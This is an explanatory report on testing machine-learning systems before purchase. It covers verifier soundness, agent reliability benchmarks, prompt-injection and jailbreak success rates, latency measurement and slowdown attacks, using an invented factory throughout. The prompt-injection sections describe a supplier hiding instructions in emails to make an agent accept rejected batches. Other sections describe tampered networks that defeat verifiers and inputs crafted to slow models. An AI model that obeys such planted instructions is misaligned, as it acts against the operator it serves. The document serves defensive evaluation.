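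Weak proving methods explain very little of this difference, because at 8/255 the verifier left only 1.34% of the images undecided. The provable network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, which is lower than the leader's appears to be. Its training method, MTL-IBP, favors networks with tight interval bounds, which are simpler and less accurate. The proving method is a bigger limitation at 2/255, where the wider of the two networks has better clean accuracy, at 85.37%, but the verifier proved only 60.28% of the images robust and ran out of time on 14.33%.

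For most buyers of image classifiers, the attack-tested model is probably the better choice. Its score would have to fall by more than half to drop below the provable network's. New attacks have cut the scores of some unusual defences by that much, including the one with dummy labels, but ordinary adversarial training has held up well since 2018. Proofs are more useful for small networks that have few inputs and whose errors have serious consequences, such as those used for collision avoidance. A verifier can cover whole regions of these networks' inputs, and the loss of accuracy may be small.

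### How a proof can be wrong

A verifier is sound if everything it declares proved is true. Like any large program, it can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT had 94 and alpha-beta-CROWN had one. Most of Agate's came from a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. An invalid counterexample does little harm because anyone can run the model on it and see that it doesn't work, but a false proof is much harder to notice.

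The competition therefore includes tasks with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, much as Zimmermann and colleagues planted weaknesses to test attacks. Alpha-beta-CROWN's only wrong answer was on one of these 60 tasks, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

Without such a check, a faulty tool can look excellent. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. But the developers of those tasks had removed the images on which their attack succeeded, so a false proof there would probably have gone unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. A tester can guard against false proofs by running a second, independent verifier and by attacking every image that the first one reports as proved, since one successful attack refutes the proof for that image. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions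 will require verifiers to write out their proofs in a form that another program can check.

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about how a model behaves on a real computer, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Near one million, neighbouring numbers in the common 32-bit floating-point format are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to a million changes nothing.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters with a verifier whose code had been mathematically proved correct. On three normally trained networks, he found false proofs only at L2 bounds between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He also searched the test images for false proofs at the usual bounds and found none.

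Murray then altered the networks' parameters in a way that cancels out in exact arithmetic but greatly increases the rounding errors. The altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual bound. At least 24 of those proofs were false. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 proofs (7.9% of those issued) were false. Murray's own verifier adds a limit on the rounding error to each proof, and it rejected every proof that he had refuted. It takes milliseconds per image but handles only simple, fully connected networks.

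The third problem is that the deployed network may compute different results from the verified one. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions, and that order varies with the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behaved normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. Every verifier they tested missed the wrong behavior in at least some cases, and they know of none that is sound for deployed networks in general.

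Murray's results suggest that an honestly trained model is unlikely to fail in this way at ordinary bounds. The danger is greater when a supplier has a reason to cheat or someone has tampered with the file, and a buyer can't rule out either by checking accuracy. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations. The factory should therefore ask for proofs about the final converted model and a record of the number format, processor and library versions they cover. If the supplier later changes any of these, the proofs don't cover the product until someone rechecks them.

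## Testing language models and agents

The tests and proofs for image classifiers rely on a measure of how far an input has changed, a known right answer and a model that gives the same output for the same input. Testers of language models can't count on any of these. A language model writes text one token at a time, and developers increasingly use such models to build agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database.

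Suppose the invented factory adds an agent that reads suppliers' emails and updates the factory's list of accepted batches. The testers want to know whether the agent handles carelessly worded emails correctly and whether a dishonest supplier can manipulate it.

### Why the image procedure does not transfer

Text has no good counterpart to a limit on pixel changes. Edit distance counts the characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. A limit on it would allow "Reject batch 12" to become "Reject batch 13", which calls for a different action, but could exclude "Please don't accept the twelfth batch", which means the same as the original. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that such measures fail to capture meaning, so a person or another model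 has to judge whether two texts are equivalent.

Right answers are open-ended too. There are thousands of acceptable summaries of a supplier's complaint, and no label to compare them with. The model doesn't even have a single output for each input. It gives every possible response $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ a probability:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, x)$$

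Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so one different token near the start can change everything after it. Testers can often set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token every time. The output may still vary with the number of requests the server handles together, because of the same rounding differences that can invalidate a robustness proof.

### Rewording, typing errors and faulty tools

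The Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to harmless variation. It used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, that require web browsing, reading files or running code. The second was 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in τ-bench, which simulates these interactions. The study excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

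| Test | What the researchers changed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The instructions, in five versions per task | Typing errors, abbreviations, sentence fragments |
| Format | The data and tool descriptions the agent reads | "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM"; field names change style |
| Tool faults | The replies to some tool calls | Timeouts, server errors, incomplete data |
| Repetition | Nothing | The same task five times |

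For each of the first three tests, they divided accuracy under the change by ordinary accuracy and capped the result at 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with the change}}{\text{accuracy without it}},\; 1\right)$$

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% after rewording has $R = 0.9$. This ratio can hide changes on individual tasks, because gains and losses cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail 15 tasks it used to solve and solve 15 it used to fail, $R$ is still 1. Testers should therefore also count the tasks whose result changed, and compare that number with how many change when they repeat the original wording.

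The models differed most clearly in how they handled rewording. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools leave an agent few ways to go wrong, while on GAIA a slight misreading can lead it to run a different web search. If they are right, a good score on a tightly structured task is little evidence that an agent will do well on an open-ended one.

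The wording test also works only if GPT-4o, the language model that wrote the new versions, kept the meaning. In one published example, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris, which solves part of the puzzle for the agent. Another rewording might lose a detail and make a task impossible. People need to check a sample of the new versions before blaming the agent for a failure.

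Most models scored close to 1 with changed formats and tool faults, but the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the test program starts a fault on 20% of calls, then retries up to three times by itself, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail:

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

That is about 2% of calls, so an agent that makes ten calls would meet no error in four tasks out of five. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only some of the conditions agents meet in practice. The factory would do better to switch off its own parts database mid-task and see what the agent does.

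### Repeating the same task

To measure consistency, the researchers ran each of $T$ tasks $K$ times and calculated $\hat{p}_t$, the share of successful runs for task $t$. The score is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two.

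Suppose agent A always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while agent B solves every task in four runs out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but A has a consistency score of 1 and B has a score of 0.36. The factory could use A and give the 20 hard tasks to people, but it couldn't do the same with B because nobody knows which run will fail. If B's true success rate on each task is 80%, its chance of getting a task right five times in a row is only 0.8⁵ = 33%, although its expected score on a benchmark that gives credit for any success in five tries would be 99.97%. An agent that fails every task also has a consistency score of 1, so the score is only useful alongside accuracy.

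Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Their use of tokens and computation also varied, especially on GAIA, so a single run is a poor basis for a latency or energy figure.

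Repeated runs on the same tasks are no substitute for testing on more tasks. An agent that solves 21 of the 26 airline tasks scores 81%, but the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is only about 65%.

### Confidence and the cost of mistakes

Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always answers "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone decide which results to check. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

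They define safety narrowly, as limited harm when something goes wrong, and measure it by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They keep this figure out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%. The product can also hide such a risk, since a 4% chance of a minor violation, with severity 0.25, gives the same 0.01 as a 1% chance of the worst kind. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

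Overall reliability rose much less than accuracy over the two years. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This is a useful warning, but the result is tentative because it comes from two benchmarks with one agent program for each. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the choice of metrics is partly subjective and that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They put that level at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences.

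### Prompt injection and the number of attempts

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material the model reads. For example, a supplier could hide a line in an email telling the factory's agent to accept a rejected batch. Language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with no reliable boundary between them. Testers call an injection direct if the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect if it arrives in outside content, such as a web page or a file.

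The usual measure is the attack success rate, and it means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 1% and $k$ = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A supplier who can send 100 emails would probably get one through.

Attempts are seldom independent in practice. A 1% average success rate could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding in every scenario, or that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. After 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker has broken about 63% of scenarios in the first case and 1% in the second. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate over many attempts, because they can't calculate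 it from the rate for one.

Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% after 20 tries. The measured figure after 200 tries was 78.6%, so attacks kept failing in some scenarios, but a reader who saw only the 17.8% would badly underestimate the risk.

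### What the developers report

Developers publish these figures in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Some cards give results with and without safeguards, such as filters that look for injections. The browser figures in this table come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, and the others come from VentureBeat.

| Model | Test | Attack success without safeguards | With safeguards |
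|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | 0.68% | 0.00% |

For the same model, safeguards stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in one setting and nine-tenths in the other. A company that builds its own agent on the model may not get the developer's safeguards, in which case the higher attack success rates measured without them apply. The fall from 80.41% to 0.68% between two models on one test is strong evidence of improvement, at least against the attacks in that test.

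Comparisons between cards are riskier. In a coding environment, Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in February. In June, Claude Fable 5 had a rate of 0.41% and Opus 4.8 had 2.09%, according to Digital Applied (2026), but the newer models may have faced a harder test. Anthropic assessed another model, Sonnet 5, partly with a new benchmark.

The 0.41% figure is also ambiguous without a denominator. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke within 200 attempts, the model is very robust. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, the attacker could have broken up to 56% of scenarios, assuming independent attempts.

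Anthropic's results continued to improve through the year. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan that allows 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5, which came out in July. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

Opus 5 also had no failures across 129 browser scenarios. A model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still have about a 5% chance of that result. This calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try, and nobody can draw such a sample.

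OpenAI instead reports the share of attacks resisted. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the company reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The second figure means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, but this isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 because the two companies used different tests. If OpenAI's figure is for single attempts, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed up to 35% of the time. Earlier cards gave buyers even less to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 didn't show how rates changed with repeated attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates.

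### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) doubt that researchers can tell whether defences are getting better. They argue that a decade of work left the simple, well-defined problem of small pixel changes largely unsolved, and that researchers have now moved to problems that are worse in every respect.

Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. A jailbreak, an attempt to make a language model produce content its developer forbids, succeeds if the output is "harmful", which has no formal definition. The input to a jailbreak also has no natural limit. An attacker can change an image only in ways that keep the correct label the same, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog doesn't count. A jailbreak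 can use any text, because forbidden content should never appear whatever the input.

Attacks on language models are also harder to find, because text changes in whole tokens and gradient searches work poorly on it. Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find attacks that automated searches miss. On image classifiers, testers can check an attack by removing the limit on how much it may change the image, since it should then always succeed. This check is less reliable on language models. Schwinn and colleagues observe that even unlimited attacks on them often fail without a lot of manual work, so a failed attack could mean a robust model or a poor search. As with image classifiers, some defences have done worse against testers who adapted their attacks to the defence than in their original tests.

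Evaluation is harder because testers have to decide whether each attack worked. They usually give this job to another language model, called a judge. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a harmless one, as a success for the attacker. If a defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, the two will miss the same attacks, and the defence will look better than it is.

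Small judging errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is $p$, and the judge wrongly flags a share $a$ of failed attacks and misses a share $b$ of successful ones, the measured rate is

$$m = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a$$

Take invented values of 2% for $p$, 3% for $a$ and 10% for $b$. The measured rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true one, and a model that resisted every attack would still score 3%. Testers can have people label a sample of the answers, estimate $a$ and $b$ from it, and solve for $p$:

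$$p = \frac{m-a}{1-a-b}$$

When an attack tries to make an agent take a particular action, testers can often check whether the attack succeeded without using a judge. τ-bench compares the airline's database at the end of a task with the correct one, and the factory could check its list of accepted batches in the same way.

Closed models cause a different problem because providers update them without notice. Schwinn and colleagues describe an attack that worked on leading proprietary models until updated versions resisted it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the providers had fixed the weakness or only blocked that attack. The judge may also be a closed model. If a measured rate falls from 5% to 3% between spring and autumn, the model, its filters or the judge may have changed. Testers who keep the old answers can rescore them with the new judge, which at least shows how much of the difference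 comes from the judge. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 review, adds that rankings of agents depend on the choice of tasks and the software that runs them.

### Simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis and propose starting with narrower problems. A test could check whether the model used a slur, which is much easier to detect than whether an output is harmful. Or developers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Testers would then know that a successful attack exists, so an attack method that can't find it is too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues use planted weaknesses in image models in much the same way. Schwinn and colleagues also want providers to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

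Rando and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to simple tests, which is that such tests may stop reflecting real threats. Attackers face a whole system with filters and monitoring, and people have found serious weaknesses that automated tests on simplified problems did not reveal. Progress on a narrow test could then create false confidence, as it did when classifiers performed well against small pixel changes but a sticker could fool them. Rando and colleagues still favour well-defined sub-problems for scientific work, but think attacks on vaguer problems are worth demonstrating when the danger is clear and immediate.

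Prompt injection suits the simpler approach because testers can often check directly whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. The falling attack success rates of 2026 suggest that the title of Rando and colleagues' paper is too pessimistic here. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average but say that the worst case has barely improved, and success rates against a fixed set of attacks can't show whether that is true. The factory needs evidence on both the average and the worst case. It can put instructions to accept rejected batches into several hundred test emails, check the list after each one, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. It should also pay skilled people to attack the complete agent, with a stated number of attempts and a record of every one that works.

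## Measuring latency

Robustness tests don't measure how quickly a model answers. In the invented factory, correctly labelling a part "cracked" is useless if the part has already passed the gate that removes rejects. The factory therefore requires the model to return 99% of its answers within 50 milliseconds when the production line runs at normal speed.

Latency is the time between a request and its answer. Throughput is the number of requests a system completes per second. Tail latency is the response time that only a small share of requests exceed, such as 1% for the 99th percentile.

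### Why the average misleads

Suppose the testers time 1,000 requests, of which 980 take 10 ms and 20 take 200 ms. The mean is

$$\frac{980 \times 10 + 20 \times 200}{1{,}000} = 13.8 \text{ ms}$$

and the median, the middle value, is 10 ms. To find the 99th percentile, the testers sort the times from shortest to longest and take the 990th, which is 200 ms. Only 98% of the answers arrive within 50 ms, so the system fails, although its mean is little more than a quarter of the limit.

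Sampling error affects percentiles as well as accuracy. If the factory wanted 95% confidence that at least 99% of answers are on time, a test of 1,000 requests could include no more than four late ones. But late answers tend to come in bursts, for example while another program is using the processor, so the test has to run long enough to include many of them.

### Setting up the test

A latency figure applies to one model on one computer with one set of software. Before measuring, testers fix and record the processor, its power settings, the driver and library versions, the numerical precision and the batch size.

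Numerical precision is on the list because lowering it can change a model's answers as well as its speed. If testers time a version with parameters rounded to 8 bits but run the robustness attacks on the 32-bit original, their report combines the speed of one model with the robustness of another.

The batch size is the number of inputs the computer processes together. Suppose the factory's computer takes 10 ms for one picture and 32 ms for a batch of 32. Batching raises throughput from 100 to 1,000 pictures a second. A supplier who advertises "1 ms per picture" may have divided the 32 ms by 32. But if a part passes the camera every 50 ms, the first picture waits 1,550 ms for the batch to fill and gets its answer after 1,582 ms. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) describes this as a typical trade-off, in which tuning for throughput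 increases latency and tuning for latency reduces throughput.

The next step is to warm up the system. The first requests are often slow because the computer is still loading parameters and preparing code, so testers discard their timings unless the product has to respond as soon as someone switches it on. Testers should also wait until the processor is as hot as it will be in service, since many processors slow down as they heat up.

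The test inputs should vary as much as real ones. A language model's server often caches results from processing earlier prompts, so a tester who sends the same prompt repeatedly may be timing the reuse of those results. *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, lists input length, output length and cache state among the factors that determine latency.

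### When the clock starts

The clock has to start when a request arrives, because the request may wait in a queue before processing begins. If ten pictures arrive together and are processed one at a time, at 10 ms each, every answer takes 10 ms when timed from the start of its processing. The answers take 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 ms when timed from arrival, and five of the ten miss the 50 ms limit.

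The program that sends the test requests can hide queueing too. Suppose a part arrives every 50 ms, or 2,000 parts every 100 seconds, and the computer freezes for one second in each 100. The 20 parts that arrive during the freeze have to wait, as do a few that arrive while the computer catches up. In total, 24 of the 2,000 answers (1.2%) take longer than 50 ms, so the system fails. A test program that waits for each answer before sending the next picture would record only one late answer per freeze, and the system would pass easily.

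Queues grow quickly as a computer approaches full use. If requests arrive at random, each takes the same time $s$ to process and the computer is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, the mean latency is

$$s + \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

| Share of time busy | Mean latency for $s$ = 10 ms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 ms |
| 80% | 30 ms |
| 90% | 55 ms |
| 95% | 105 ms |
| 99% | 505 ms |

The same computer can therefore pass or fail depending on the load the testers choose. Parts on a belt arrive more evenly than this formula assumes, so the best test would replay arrival times recorded at the factory on a busy day.

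Testing at the limit of a system's capacity gives erratic results. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes an automated check that marked server clusters as failing even though their processors were healthy. One cause was a tight latency limit applied at the point where the servers became saturated, and the engineers plan to test below that point.

IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026) points out that latency measured on a user's computer includes delays from the network, the gateway and security filters, all of which a clock inside the model server misses. The factory's criterion covers the whole system, so its clock should run from when the camera is triggered until the gate receives the answer. Requests that fail or time out count as late, because otherwise a system could improve its score by dropping its slowest requests.

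### First token and later tokens

Language models deliver their answers piece by piece, so one number is not enough. Time to first token is the wait before any output appears. It includes time in the queue and the time the model needs to read the prompt. Time per output token is the average gap after that. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) defines them for a request sent at time $s$ whose $n$ tokens arrive at times $c_0, \dots, c_{n-1}$:

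$$\text{TTFT} = c_0 - s, \qquad \text{TPOT} = \frac{c_{n-1} - c_0}{n-1}$$

A language model takes TTFT + $(n-1)$ × TPOT to generate an answer of $n$ tokens, where TTFT is the time to first token and TPOT is the average time for each later token. If the first token takes 1.5 seconds and each later one takes 15 ms, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 16.5 seconds.

The second measure, time per output token, is an average, so it can hide pauses. If 99 gaps between tokens last 10 ms and one lasts a second, the average is 19.9 ms, which looks smooth. Testers who care about pauses should report the 99th percentile of the individual gaps. The acceptable speed depends on the reader. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) puts typical reading speed at six tokens a second, or about 167 ms per token.

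Time to first token understates the wait for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, when the provider hides those steps. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) instead uses the time to the first visible token. A model that writes 2,000 hidden tokens at 15 ms each keeps the user waiting for 30 seconds, even if the first hidden token came almost immediately. For an agent that updates a database, only the time to the last token matters, because the agent can't act on an incomplete instruction.

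### MLPerf Inference

The best-known speed tests for machine learning are the MLPerf benchmarks, run by the industry group MLCommons. MLPerf Inference fixes a model, a dataset and a minimum accuracy, and companies submit results for their own hardware. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists four scenarios:

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Reported result | Standard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
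| Single stream | Each one when the previous one is finished | 90th percentile latency | 1,024 queries |
| Multistream | The same, with eight inputs per query | 99th percentile latency | 270,336 queries |
| Server | At random | Highest rate at which 99% of answers meet a latency limit | 270,336 queries |
| Offline | All at the start | Throughput | 24,576 inputs |

The odd number 270,336 comes from statistics. To estimate a share $p$ to within a margin $m$, a test needs about

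$$n = \frac{z^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

requests. With $p$ = 0.99, a margin of 0.05 percentage points and 99% confidence ($z$ = 2.576), $n$ is 262,742, and the next multiple of 8,192 is 270,336. Slow systems would need hours for that many. According to MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines*, a rule called early stopping lets most runs finish in about ten minutes. A shorter run has to meet a slightly stricter percentile to make up for the greater uncertainty.

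Large language models take so long per request that their tests use far fewer. The minimum for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, is 4,388 queries, which widens the margin to about 0.4 points. MLCommons (2026) set these limits for version 6.0 of the benchmark, all at the 99th percentile:

| Model | Scenario | Time to first token | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Server | 3 s | 80 ms |
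| GPT-OSS 120B | Interactive | 2 s | 15 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2 s | 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms |

These limits are generous for some uses. The average answer in the GPT-OSS speed test has 1,250 tokens, so an answer of that length could take 103 seconds at the server limits. The rules also require the average output length to stay within 10% of the reference version's average, because a system could otherwise gain speed by shortening its answers.

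A tight latency limit can greatly reduce throughput. In version 6.0, NVIDIA reported 2.49 million tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario, 1.56 million in the server scenario and 0.25 million in the interactive one. The three results may come from systems of different sizes, so the tenfold drop from offline to interactive is only a rough guide to the effect of the latency limit.

The latest MLPerf Inference round, version 6.1, came out on 16 September 2026 with results from a record 30 organisations. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), it added tests of a coding agent on a small local machine and of a chain of models that finds documents and answers questions from them. Two interactive tests also allowed speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them in one pass.

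### How far the results carry over

MLPerf results show what a system can do after specialists have tuned it. In the "closed" division, submitters must use the reference model without retraining it, but they can rewrite the software that runs it and reduce the model's precision as long as accuracy stays above the target. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone raised one system's throughput by up to 2.7 times between two rounds, so a buyer running the older software on the same hardware could get little more than a third of the new figure. Digital Matters adds that headline results are often the best in their category and the median system may be much slower.

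Comparisons between vendors also need care. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel submitted different configurations, models and scenarios for MLPerf version 6.0, each showing its own products at their best.

A system can also score well in MLPerf and still fail the factory's criterion. The system with 980 fast and 20 slow answers would score 10 ms in the single-stream scenario, because that scenario reports the 90th percentile. It also sends each request only after the previous one has been answered, so it can't measure queueing delays. The factory can use MLPerf to draw up a shortlist of computers, but it has to time its own model on its own line.

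MLCommons has started a second benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, that is closer to ordinary use. The test program contacts the model over a network, as a customer would, and repeats the measurement at different numbers of simultaneous requests (MLCommons, 2026). The charts show only measured points, because a smooth line between two good points could hide a sharp rise in tail latency or a load at which memory runs out. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that a new set of results appeared on 16 November 2026.

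### Why operation counts predict speed poorly

Developers often describe a model's cost by the number of multiplications and additions it needs for one input. The count is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on the hardware, which is also its weakness. A processor has to fetch parameters and intermediate results from memory as well as do arithmetic. If it can overlap the two, the time for each step is at least

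$$\max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

A hypothetical processor can perform 100 trillion operations and move one trillion bytes per second. Layer A of a network needs two billion operations and moves 10 million bytes. Layer B needs 200 million operations but moves 50 million bytes.

| | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory | Minimum time |
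|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 20 µs | 10 µs | 20 µs |
| Layer B | 2 µs | 50 µs | 50 µs |

Layer B requires a tenth as many operations as layer A but takes two and a half times as long to run. A developer who replaced A with B to save operations would make the model slower.

Language models run into this limit constantly because they reread the parameters involved from memory for each token they produce. Batching helps because several requests can share one read. Even the formula gives only a minimum, since it leaves out the time to start each step and any waiting between steps. Operation counts can help compare models of similar design on the same hardware, but they can't support a latency claim in milliseconds.

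### Worst-case execution time

A latency percentile may be too weak a criterion for a system that steers or brakes. MLPerf's automotive test, which detects objects around a car, reports the 99.9th percentile, and that puts no limit on the slowest answer in every 1,000.

Engineers of safety-critical controllers therefore look for the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on a given processor with any permitted input, as aviation rules already require. The longest observed time is only a lower limit on the worst case, much as accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness. If the worst delay occurs only when three independent events coincide, each present in one run out of 1,000, it occurs on average once in a billion runs. At 20 runs a second, that is about once every 19 months. Some testers add a margin, such as 20%, to the longest observed time, but this is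 a convention and doesn't guarantee that the worst case falls within the margin.

A real bound comes from analysing the program and the processor:

1. List every path through the program, with a maximum number of repetitions for each loop.
2. Calculate the longest time each piece of code can take on this processor. Wherever the analysis can't show that a value is already in fast memory, assume that it has to come from slow memory.
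3. Find the path with the largest total.

The first step is easy for most image classifiers, which run the same code for every picture. The second is very hard on graphics processors, the chips that run most large models. Thousands of small tasks share the same memory, so the time each one takes depends on the others. Manufacturers publish little about how the chip schedules these tasks, and the driver software is often closed. The clock speed may also change with temperature.

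An analyst can assume the worst case at every step, but the resulting latency bound may be too high to use. Suppose a program makes a million memory reads in sequence, each taking 10 ns normally and 500 ns when other tasks interfere. The reads normally take 10 ms in total, but the safe bound is 500 ms.

Engineers can make the analysis easier by choosing a simpler processor, fixing its clock speed and running nothing else on it. They can also fit a statistical curve to the longest observed times and extrapolate to estimate rarer delays. The estimate holds only if the tests included the conditions that cause those delays.

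Another approach is to limit the harm from a late answer. An independent timer can send a part to a human inspector if the model has not answered within 50 ms. This works well in the factory, where a few extra inspections cost little, but much less well in an aircraft on final approach, unless a simpler system with a proven time limit can take over.

### Inputs that make a model run longer

Latency depends on the input as well as on the machine and its load, because some inputs need more computation than others. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Sponge Examples* (2021) that an attacker can search for such inputs. They started with a pool of random inputs, measured the time or energy each one took, kept those that took the most, and combined and altered them to make the next pool. They did not need to know the model's parameters.

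The attack worked best on text. A string of rare characters can split into many more tokens than an ordinary sentence of the same length, and it may also lead to a longer output. The attack raised the energy use of some language models by a factor of 10 to 200 and increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from about 1 ms to 6 seconds. Image classifiers were much less affected, because the attack could only make more of a network's internal values nonzero, which uses extra energy on chips that skip multiplications by zero.

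Models that find several objects in a picture are more vulnerable to deliberate slowdowns than classifiers. After the network has run, a separate routine usually compares the candidate objects in pairs to remove duplicates. Ten times as many candidates can mean about 100 times as many comparisons, so an attacker can slow the system down with a picture that produces thousands of false candidates.

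Reasoning models have made the problem more common, because a hard question can lead to thousands of extra tokens even without an attacker. A dishonest supplier could make the factory's email agent generate extra tokens by hiding a long logic puzzle in a message. Attackers can also target the serving software, which shares one machine among many users. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attack on this software that uses the time between tokens to infer how full the server's memory is.

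A few slow requests can delay all the others. Suppose a server is busy 50% of the time and an attacker makes 1% of requests take 100 times as long. The total work rises by a factor of 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so the server is busy 99.5% of the time and long queues form. A latency test with ordinary inputs would not have revealed this problem.

An acceptance test should therefore give deliberate slowdowns their own threat model and criterion, as it does for deliberate errors. The testers search for slow inputs and run each one several times to check that the input is the cause, since a slowdown that doesn't appear every time probably comes from the machine. They then send the slow inputs at a stated rate alongside normal traffic and measure the tail latency of the normal requests.

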